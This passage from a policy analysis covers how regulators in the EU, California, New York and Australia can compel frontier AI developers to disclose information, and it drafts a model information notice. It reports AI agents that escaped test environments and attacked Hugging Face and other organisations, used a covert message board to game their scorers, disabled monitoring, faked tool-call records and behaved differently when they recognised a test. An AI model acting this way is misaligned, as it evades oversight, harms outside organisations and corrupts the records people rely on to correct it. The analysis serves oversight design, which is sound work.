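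Euractiv reported that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine it for ignoring that one. The two steps resemble the DSA's simple requests and formal decisions. Article 101 does not mention a second request, so the Commission may have chosen this procedure to guard against legal challenges.

Several developers had by then lost control of AI agents, systems that use software tools with little human direction. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google reported a similar incident in September, as Soares (2026) noted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test,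 partly by guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This makes eSafety's practice of sending a notice even to a willing company look sensible.

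It is unclear whether these requests were separate from the August ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates them to October and says the Commission asked for more detail about the breaches, including whether they affected organisations in the EU. But when Virkkunen described the requests in October, she listed much the same subjects as in August and did not name the recipients.

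On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Opening proceedings would start the procedure that can lead to a fine, in which the Commission must set out its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond. Officials would gain no new power to ask questions, because they can use all their investigative powers before proceedings open.

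### Whether the Act covers internal tests

The companies may have a good defence. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act therefore does not apply to the incidents. If they are right, the EU's rules would not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, when it may have few safeguards and the developer is still finding out what it can do.

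The Commission can point to the wording of the safety duties. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. A company could argue that this covers only flaws that arise in development and cause harm after release. That reading is possible, but it would let a developer ignore a risk that materialises a week before launch. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

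A second argument concerns models that a company uses itself. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. The argument would help the Commission if the escaped agents were also doing ordinary work at the company, but much less with an experimental model that existed only in a test.

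Whether the AI Act applied may therefore depend on which model escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its models as experimental. If the Claude model was already on sale when Anthropic tested it, Anthropic would find it harder to rely on the exclusion for testing before release. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act. This is some evidence that the Act applied, although a cautious company might report an incident without accepting that it had to.

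The Commission needs some of these facts to decide whether the exclusion applies. A developer could still refuse, arguing that they are not necessary for assessing compliance with a law that does not cover the test. X raised a similar objection to Australia's minimum age bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission, so for now the argument is more likely to affect a fine than to keep the Commission from getting information.

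### Reporting duties in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

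California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's legislators first passed a rather different bill, then rewrote it to resemble California's law after negotiations with the governor.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
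| **Who has the main duties** | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers with revenue above US$500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Much the same group |
| **What they publish** | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same documents |
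| **What they send officials** | Full safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Critical safety incidents; a statement of who owns the company |
| **Incident deadline** | From 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for other serious harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
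| **Maximum penalty, including for false statements** | €15 million or 3% of turnover | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for repeat violations |
| **Staff who report problems** | Protection under the EU's general whistleblower law; an AI Office reporting tool | Protection for staff who work on serious safety risks; an anonymous internal channel | No special protection beyond general employment law |
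| **Can officials ask their own questions?** | Yes, under Article 91 | Not under SB 53 itself | Mostly no, though a new state office can write further rules |

The American laws leave most of the drafting to the company. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over US$1 billion in damage. The developer must then follow the framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about it, though statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague promises, because a promise to test each model "appropriately" is much harder to break than a promise to test it for 200 hours.

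One of the first disputes over such wording began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model combined strong hacking ability with the ability to act on its own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. SB 53 gives officials no right to ask questions, so they cannot simply write to OpenAI for the test results that would show whether the model had both abilities.

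SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody. The attack might still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could reasonably disagree with the state about each of these conditions, and the developer decides first whether to report. The EU's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better, if the Act covers testing at all.

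SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about developers' internal use of their models, because it expressly requires them to report the resulting risks. California's Office of Emergency Services receives these reports confidentially, so the public will learn little from them. SB 53 also doesn't empower the office to send developers follow-up questions like those eSafety sent Twitter.

### Australia's questions to chatbot companies

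In October 2025 eSafety sent transparency notices to four providers of AI companions (Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub), asking how they protected children from sexually explicit conversations and from encouragement of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. eSafety issued them under the same power as the Twitter notice, with penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. Since March 2026, industry codes have also required AI chatbots to keep such material from children, and the draft duty of care extended to AI services.

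These powers cover what a service does to its users in Australia. They are poorly suited to questions about stolen weights or an agent that escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco, which may not involve any users in Australia. A small companion service may also run on a model another company trained. Its operator can describe the filters it added, but probably doesn't know what was in the training data or which dangerous abilities the developer tested for. eSafety would have to leave those questions out of a notice to the service, or it would need a legal basis for sending them to the developer.

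The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask similar questions without first suspecting a breach. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to report on how their companion chatbots affect children. A year later, reports suggested that the agency was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The FTC's job is to prevent unfair competition and protect consumers, so it can pursue a misleading safety claim more easily than a risky experiment that a company never mentioned to customers.

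### California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 gives California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, no power to question developers, so he used older powers. After the Hugging Face attack, he opened an investigation and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November 2026. The claims Xinhua describes rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that covers interference with rights shared by a whole community.

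The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of them, but the figures may count different things. One escaped agent that enters four systems could be one incident in a company's report and four in a reply to a subpoena, just as Facebook's complaint numbers changed with the unit it counted. No court has yet examined the figures.

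A lawsuit can uncover how such numbers were produced. Each side can demand documents and written answers from the other and question witnesses under oath, so Bonta's lawyers could ask an engineer what counted as an incident and who decided which ones to publish. These powers are stronger than any in SB 53, but using them is slow, OpenAI can ask the judge to keep sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement could end the process before anyone testifies.

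The financial penalty could be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. Bonta wants US$2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents, the total would be at least US$265,000. If it counted each person who saw a misleading statement, the total could be far higher. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which probably matters more to the company.

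OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. As Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack. Bonta is using some of that openness against the company, citing its disclosure that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer, which is a good argument for requiring such reports from all of them.

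### Federal pre-emption and compelled speech

The federal government opposes some state disclosure laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told officials to identify laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

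An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. The administration needs Congress to pass a statute that pre-empts state laws, or a court to find that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with valid federal rules. Congress has been reluctant to pass such a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Supporters of pre-emption reasonably object to duplicate reporting. From January, a developer will have 72 hours to report an incident to New York and usually 15 days to report it to California, perhaps under slightly different definitions. A single federal form would avoid this. But Duball describes the framework that Trump presented in autumn 2026 as self-regulatory, so replacing state laws with it could leave no American official with a legal right to the reports. SB 53 offers a less drastic solution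 by letting California accept an incident report made under a suitable federal standard instead of requiring a separate state report.

The First Amendment argument is strongest against duties to predict harm. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, because it made companies give opinions about harmful content. A developer could make the same argument against SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk. California could answer that whether a model helps someone make a pathogen can be tested and has little to do with political views. SB 53 also lets companies write their own frameworks, whereas AB 587 made platforms report under the state's categories of controversial speech.

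In an early test of AI disclosure laws, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over AB 2013, another California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The ruling is mildly encouraging for SB 53, but a summary of training data is much closer to plain fact than an assessment of whether a model might escape human control.

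### What developers disclose by choice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release.

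The fall in scores exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers revised their questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The scores measure how much companies disclose, so a high score does not prove that a disclosure is true or that a model is safe. IBM's result shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, but IBM has less to lose from disclosure than a frontier developer whose training methods are its main advantage over competitors.

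The largest American developers mostly scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to lead. If so, publicity will stop pushing them to disclose more long before the public has the information it needs, just as it failed to close several of the gaps that eSafety kept reporting.

Requiring publication has not been enough to fix this. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Euractiv found that many had provided only sketchy information or none. In August 2026, the Commission sent requests about copyright to companies that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions.

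## Designing an information demand for a frontier AI developer

In its first formal requests, the EU asked AI developers how they protect their models and monitor how those models are used. A developer can answer by describing its policies, and the regulator then has to check whether the description is true. Most of the drafting rules from the platform cases still apply, but AI developers differ from platforms in ways that affect what the regulator asks and how it checks the answers.

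### How AI developers differ from platforms

Regulators can investigate a platform through test accounts and user complaints, but these methods do not work for a model that a company has not released. The company may use the model for months to write code or run experiments, during which outsiders cannot test it and no customer will notice if it misbehaves.

Tests are also harder to trust because some models show signs of recognising them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. A company could truthfully report that a model passed every test even though the model acts differently in ordinary use. A model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, unlike Volkswagen's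 cars, which engineers designed to do so in emissions tests.

Leaked answers from an AI developer could also do more lasting harm than leaked answers from a platform. A platform can change its detection systems if offenders learn how they work. But a precise account of how a developer guards its model's weights could help someone steal them, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

Measurement methods are also less settled. A platform can count the posts it removed, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would sabotage its developer's work. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model because one gave it better tools or more attempts. A regulator will usually learn more by asking what the company did and observed than by asking for a score.

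Only a few companies train the most capable models, which makes the regulator's work easier because it can read every answer closely and visit each company. But with so few companies, publishing only an industry total wouldn't protect their secrets, because each could subtract its own figure and learn a lot about the others.

### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's records

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as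 it works. It also gave them a copy of a message board that the agents had built inside a store of software packages, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had hacking tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to fool the software that scored them. Their reasoning suggested that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers, which they had already worked out. They expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers, but OpenAI had not implemented that check. A questionnaire sent in July would probably not have revealed this, because OpenAI's own understanding was still changing.

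To test whether their data were complete, the investigators also took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that their set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, although many transcripts had small gaps. This is a good method for any regulator because it compares two records that the company did not prepare for the purpose.

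The first set contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out the limits of the data, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the board and added 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the investigators would have seen mostly the agents picked out by OpenAI's first search.

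OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded both the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigation was limited to seven agreed questions, including one added at OpenAI's request, and did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. The investigators could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. They relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the transcripts, although that model was behind the other 5% of the agents. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. A regulator with legal powers would have less reason for this concern, because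 its access would not depend on an invitation.

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026). Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it might appear, because both relied on data that OpenAI had collected.

### An illustrative notice

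The five questions below are hypothetical. They ask one developer about the period from 1 July to 31 December 2026. The European Commission could probably ask most of them under the AI Act, though it is disputed whether the Act covers internal tests.

| Subject | Weak wording | Evasive answer it allows | Better wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Internal use** | What safeguards apply to your internal use of unreleased models? | "We apply safeguards appropriate to each model." | List every unreleased model that could run commands or use software tools. For each, state the first and last day of use, how many employees had access, what it could change without a person's approval, and what share of its sessions a monitor checked. |
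| **2. Safety tests** | Which safety tests did you run before release? | A list of the tests that the model passed | List every safety test that you planned, started or finished on each model that you released or listed under question 1. Give the number of attempts and all the results. If you left out or stopped a test, state who decided and why. |
| **3. Incidents** | Did you have any serious incidents? | "No incident caused serious harm." | List every event in which a model got past a limit on its access, communication or monitoring, whether or not it caused harm. State when it began, when you noticed it, when it ended, how many agents took part and which outside organisations it affected. |
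| **4. Safety framework** | Did you follow your published safety framework? | "Yes, in all material respects." | For each commitment and each model it covered, state what you did, who approved it and how you read any unclear term. List every departure, including any that you later permitted by changing the framework. |
| **5. Resources** | How much do you invest in safety? | "Hundreds of our people work on safety." | State the full-time-equivalent staff and the computing power that you used for safety work, the company-wide total of each, and what your safety teams requested but did not receive. |

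Each question also needs to specify the unit for the answer, the record that should support it, and how the developer can say that it doesn't know. The regulator then needs a way to check the answer without relying on the people who wrote it.

| Subject | Period and unit | Record to supply | Acceptable "we do not know" | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Internal use** | The six months; one version of a model | Access lists and session logs | The date when logging began, with an estimate for the time before it | Compare the list with the computing jobs on ten days that the regulator picks |
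| **2. Safety tests** | From the start of the model's training to 31 December; one test on one version | Test plans, raw results and transcripts | "We cannot interpret this result", with the reason and the raw data | An outside evaluator repeats some tests and reads transcripts chosen at random |
| **3. Incidents** | Any event that began, continued or came to light in the six months; one event for each common cause | Alerts, transcripts and internal reports | "Suspected", with the searches made and the logs missing | Search a random sample of transcripts, and ask the organisations affected |
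| **4. Safety framework** | Every version in force in the six months; one commitment applied to one model | Dated versions and records of approval | "We never decided whether this commitment applied" | Interview someone who approved the decision and someone who opposed it |
| **5. Resources** | Monthly averages; full-time equivalents and chip-hours | Time records and logs of computing jobs | A range, with the method behind it | Recalculate one month from the logs |

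In the first question, "unreleased model" means any trained version that customers could not use on the date the question covers. The definition has to include models under test. OpenAI told the investigators that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model it did not intend to release. If a notice asked only about models doing ordinary work for employees, a company could leave out that kind of model.

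The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from AI, asked companies a simpler version of this question in a survey. Companies could tick boxes for the safeguards they required when many employees used a model, such as logging everything and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. A tick would not show when logging started or which models it covered. The retention period also matters because OpenAI supplied its fullest set of transcripts in mid-August, at least 33 days after the events they recorded. Under a policy of deleting logs after 30 days, those transcripts would no longer have existed unless someone had stopped the deletion.

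A safety test is any planned attempt to find out whether a model could or would do something the company's framework treats as dangerous. The notice covers all the results because a company could otherwise choose which ones to report. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 2%, 3%, 4% and 6% of attempts in four rounds of testing, and in 31% in a fifth round after engineers give it better tools. Reporting only the average, about 9%, would understate what an attacker with good tools could do with the model.

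The regulator should also ask how often the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs, the rate is 1%. But if its reasoning mentioned a test in 600 of the runs and it behaved well in all 600, the rate in the other 400 was 2.5%. The rate when the model does not suspect a test may be higher still, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

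Raw results matter because a confident conclusion may rest on weak evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. With access to some non-public material, METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR's judgment does not show that the risk was high, but a regulator that had asked only for Anthropic's conclusion would not have learned that its support was weak.

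The notice treats events with a common cause as one incident and requires the company to report the number of agents separately, so the Hugging Face attack would count as one incident, not 700. It also covers any incident that overlaps with the six-month period, so a company can't leave one out because it started in June.

Incident counts can also make a company look worse because it monitors more. Suppose two developers run the same number of sessions. One monitors 90% of them and finds 45 incidents, while the other monitors 10% and finds eight. If the monitored sessions are typical and the monitors equally good, the first developer had about 50 incidents in total and the second about 80. The regulator needs the monitoring figures from question 1 to estimate these totals.

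For question 4, a commitment is any statement in the framework about what the company will or intends to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several kinds, including conditions for halting development, schedules for testing, and intentions to avoid underestimating what a model can do. Without this definition, a company could argue that an intention is not a commitment. Asking the company how it interpreted unclear terms should also reveal disputes like the one over OpenAI's coding model.

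Safety work is the hardest term to define, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. The notice could define it as work whose main purpose is to find, measure or reduce the risks in the framework, and ask the company to report mixed-purpose work separately. Suppose 60 people work on safety full time and 300 spend a tenth of their week on it. The company could say that 360 people work on safety, though their time adds up to only 90 full-time staff. If safety research used 2% of the company's computing power and instruction training used another 15%, a single total of 17% would be just as misleading.

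### Employees as a source of information

Logs rarely record why a company skipped a test or who objected. Employees may know, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

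OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied dismissing the researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

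The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, dispute this. Korbak reported that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that communicating with METR was his job. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. Their *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that Wang had been given that access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and had reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message. They say that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company, and they deny leaking to the press. They also write that internal policies were still developing during the unprecedented Hugging Face investigation.

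Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements. A company may have to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and may be unable to publish the details without exposing those secrets. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. But whichever account is right, the case could discourage other employees, because people who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably avoid all of them. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations, and a regulator could require every developer to supply its written rule on this.

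Employees are in a much clearer position in a compulsory interview than in an informal conversation, because the law requires them to answer and the company cannot call their answers a leak. Regulators could also interview some people chosen at random from those who had access to a model. The company would then know who had spoken to the regulator but not who had asked to, which would give some protection to those who had asked.

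### Proposals for access, auditing and incident reports

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI announced the first assessments, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objecting that the assessors have narrow scopes and cannot read staff Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

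The contracts show which questions voluntary access leaves open. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will examine at least one internal-only model during six weeks on site but cannot publish results about such models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation behind the company, will get the full findings. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also lets it block publication of an employee's account that Apollo can't prove. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

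Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. A regulator could use the declined requests as a starting point for its next notice, since specialists will already have worked out what they needed and could not get.

Several groups have proposed standard terms. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' minimum working conditions, and Transluce will use it to describe its own conditions. OpenAI issued four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but much less sense when the finding is that the company described its tests inaccurately, which it can correct in an afternoon.

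In an earlier survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies how many weeks outside evaluators had to test a model and whether the evaluators could publish their findings without the company's approval. A regulator could add both questions to the notice above. Otherwise, a company could describe a model as "independently tested" even if the evaluators had four days and the company wrote the only public summary.

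METR (2025) drafted a model safety framework for companies' regular reporting, with sections on the risks of internal use, record keeping and the resources for evaluation. In July 2026, METR proposed that outside investigators of incidents ask whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's agreement with METR the next day left out all three questions. Companies have obvious reasons to avoid them, and a regulator should include them in any notice about a serious incident.

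### Objections to detailed demands

As with platforms, answering this notice would take safety staff away from their main work. The Hugging Face investigation took up the time of at least nine OpenAI researchers during an unusually busy period. Regulators can reduce the burden by accepting existing files instead of newly written explanations, and by asking for the list of models first and details of a few of them later. The investigators also used about US$400,000 worth of free computing credits, a small amount compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A small developer could not afford that as easily, which is a good reason to limit such notices to the largest developers.

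Companies also worry that a regulator will leak or lose their secrets. The danger is real, because a government database of several developers' security arrangements would attract spies. To reduce the risk, officials can read the most sensitive records on the company's premises, as METR did, and take away only their conclusions. Separate private and public versions of a report can also help. METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Test questions need particular care, since a later model might train on published ones and learn the answers.

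It may be too early to standardise tests that researchers still disagree about. A required benchmark could become useless within a year, while companies continue to prepare their models for it. But most questions in the notice are about facts that do not depend on settled science, such as which tests a company ran and who cancelled one. Regulators could keep those questions unchanged to compare the answers over time, and revise the technical questions every year.

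Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A company can learn to give tidy answers without changing its practices, and detailed questions may even make it behave worse. If managers must report every alarming result to a regulator, they have a reason to run fewer tests that might produce one and to write less down. Random checks of original records make it riskier to give tidy answers that don't match the company's practices. Asking about cancelled tests can reveal some avoidance, but not the tests that staff were afraid to propose. The regulator can reduce the incentive to avoid tests and records by punishing missing and false records more heavily than bad results.

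### Where the platform analogy fails

Platforms make millions of similar decisions, so a sample can show how well their systems usually work. But frontier AI regulators worry about rare events that may never have happened before. If a model commits no sabotage in 3,000 independent test runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. At that rate, a company running a million sessions would expect about 1,000 acts of sabotage. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is part of what the regulator is trying to find out.

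Unlike the posts on a platform, AI agents may alter the records of their own conduct. In at least 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had faked tool calls, so the record showed a different command from the one they had run. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they might have missed more convincing fakes. Developers therefore need to keep logs where the model cannot access them, and a regulator should ask who or what could have edited a record before relying on it.

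Repeated notices suit services that last for years, but AI models are replaced much sooner. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was no longer in use when outside investigators arrived three weeks later. A six-monthly notice might therefore cover only models that the company has already replaced. After a serious incident, the regulator needs to send a separate demand within days, starting with an order to preserve the model and its logs.

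When a platform gives a wrong answer, it has usually failed to check a fact it could have known. OnlyFans, for example, could have looked up its challenge age. An AI developer may answer every question honestly, supply all its records and still not know whether its model would behave safely with more power or less supervision. A regulator can use an information notice to find out how little evidence the company has, but it needs a separate power to decide whether the company may go ahead.
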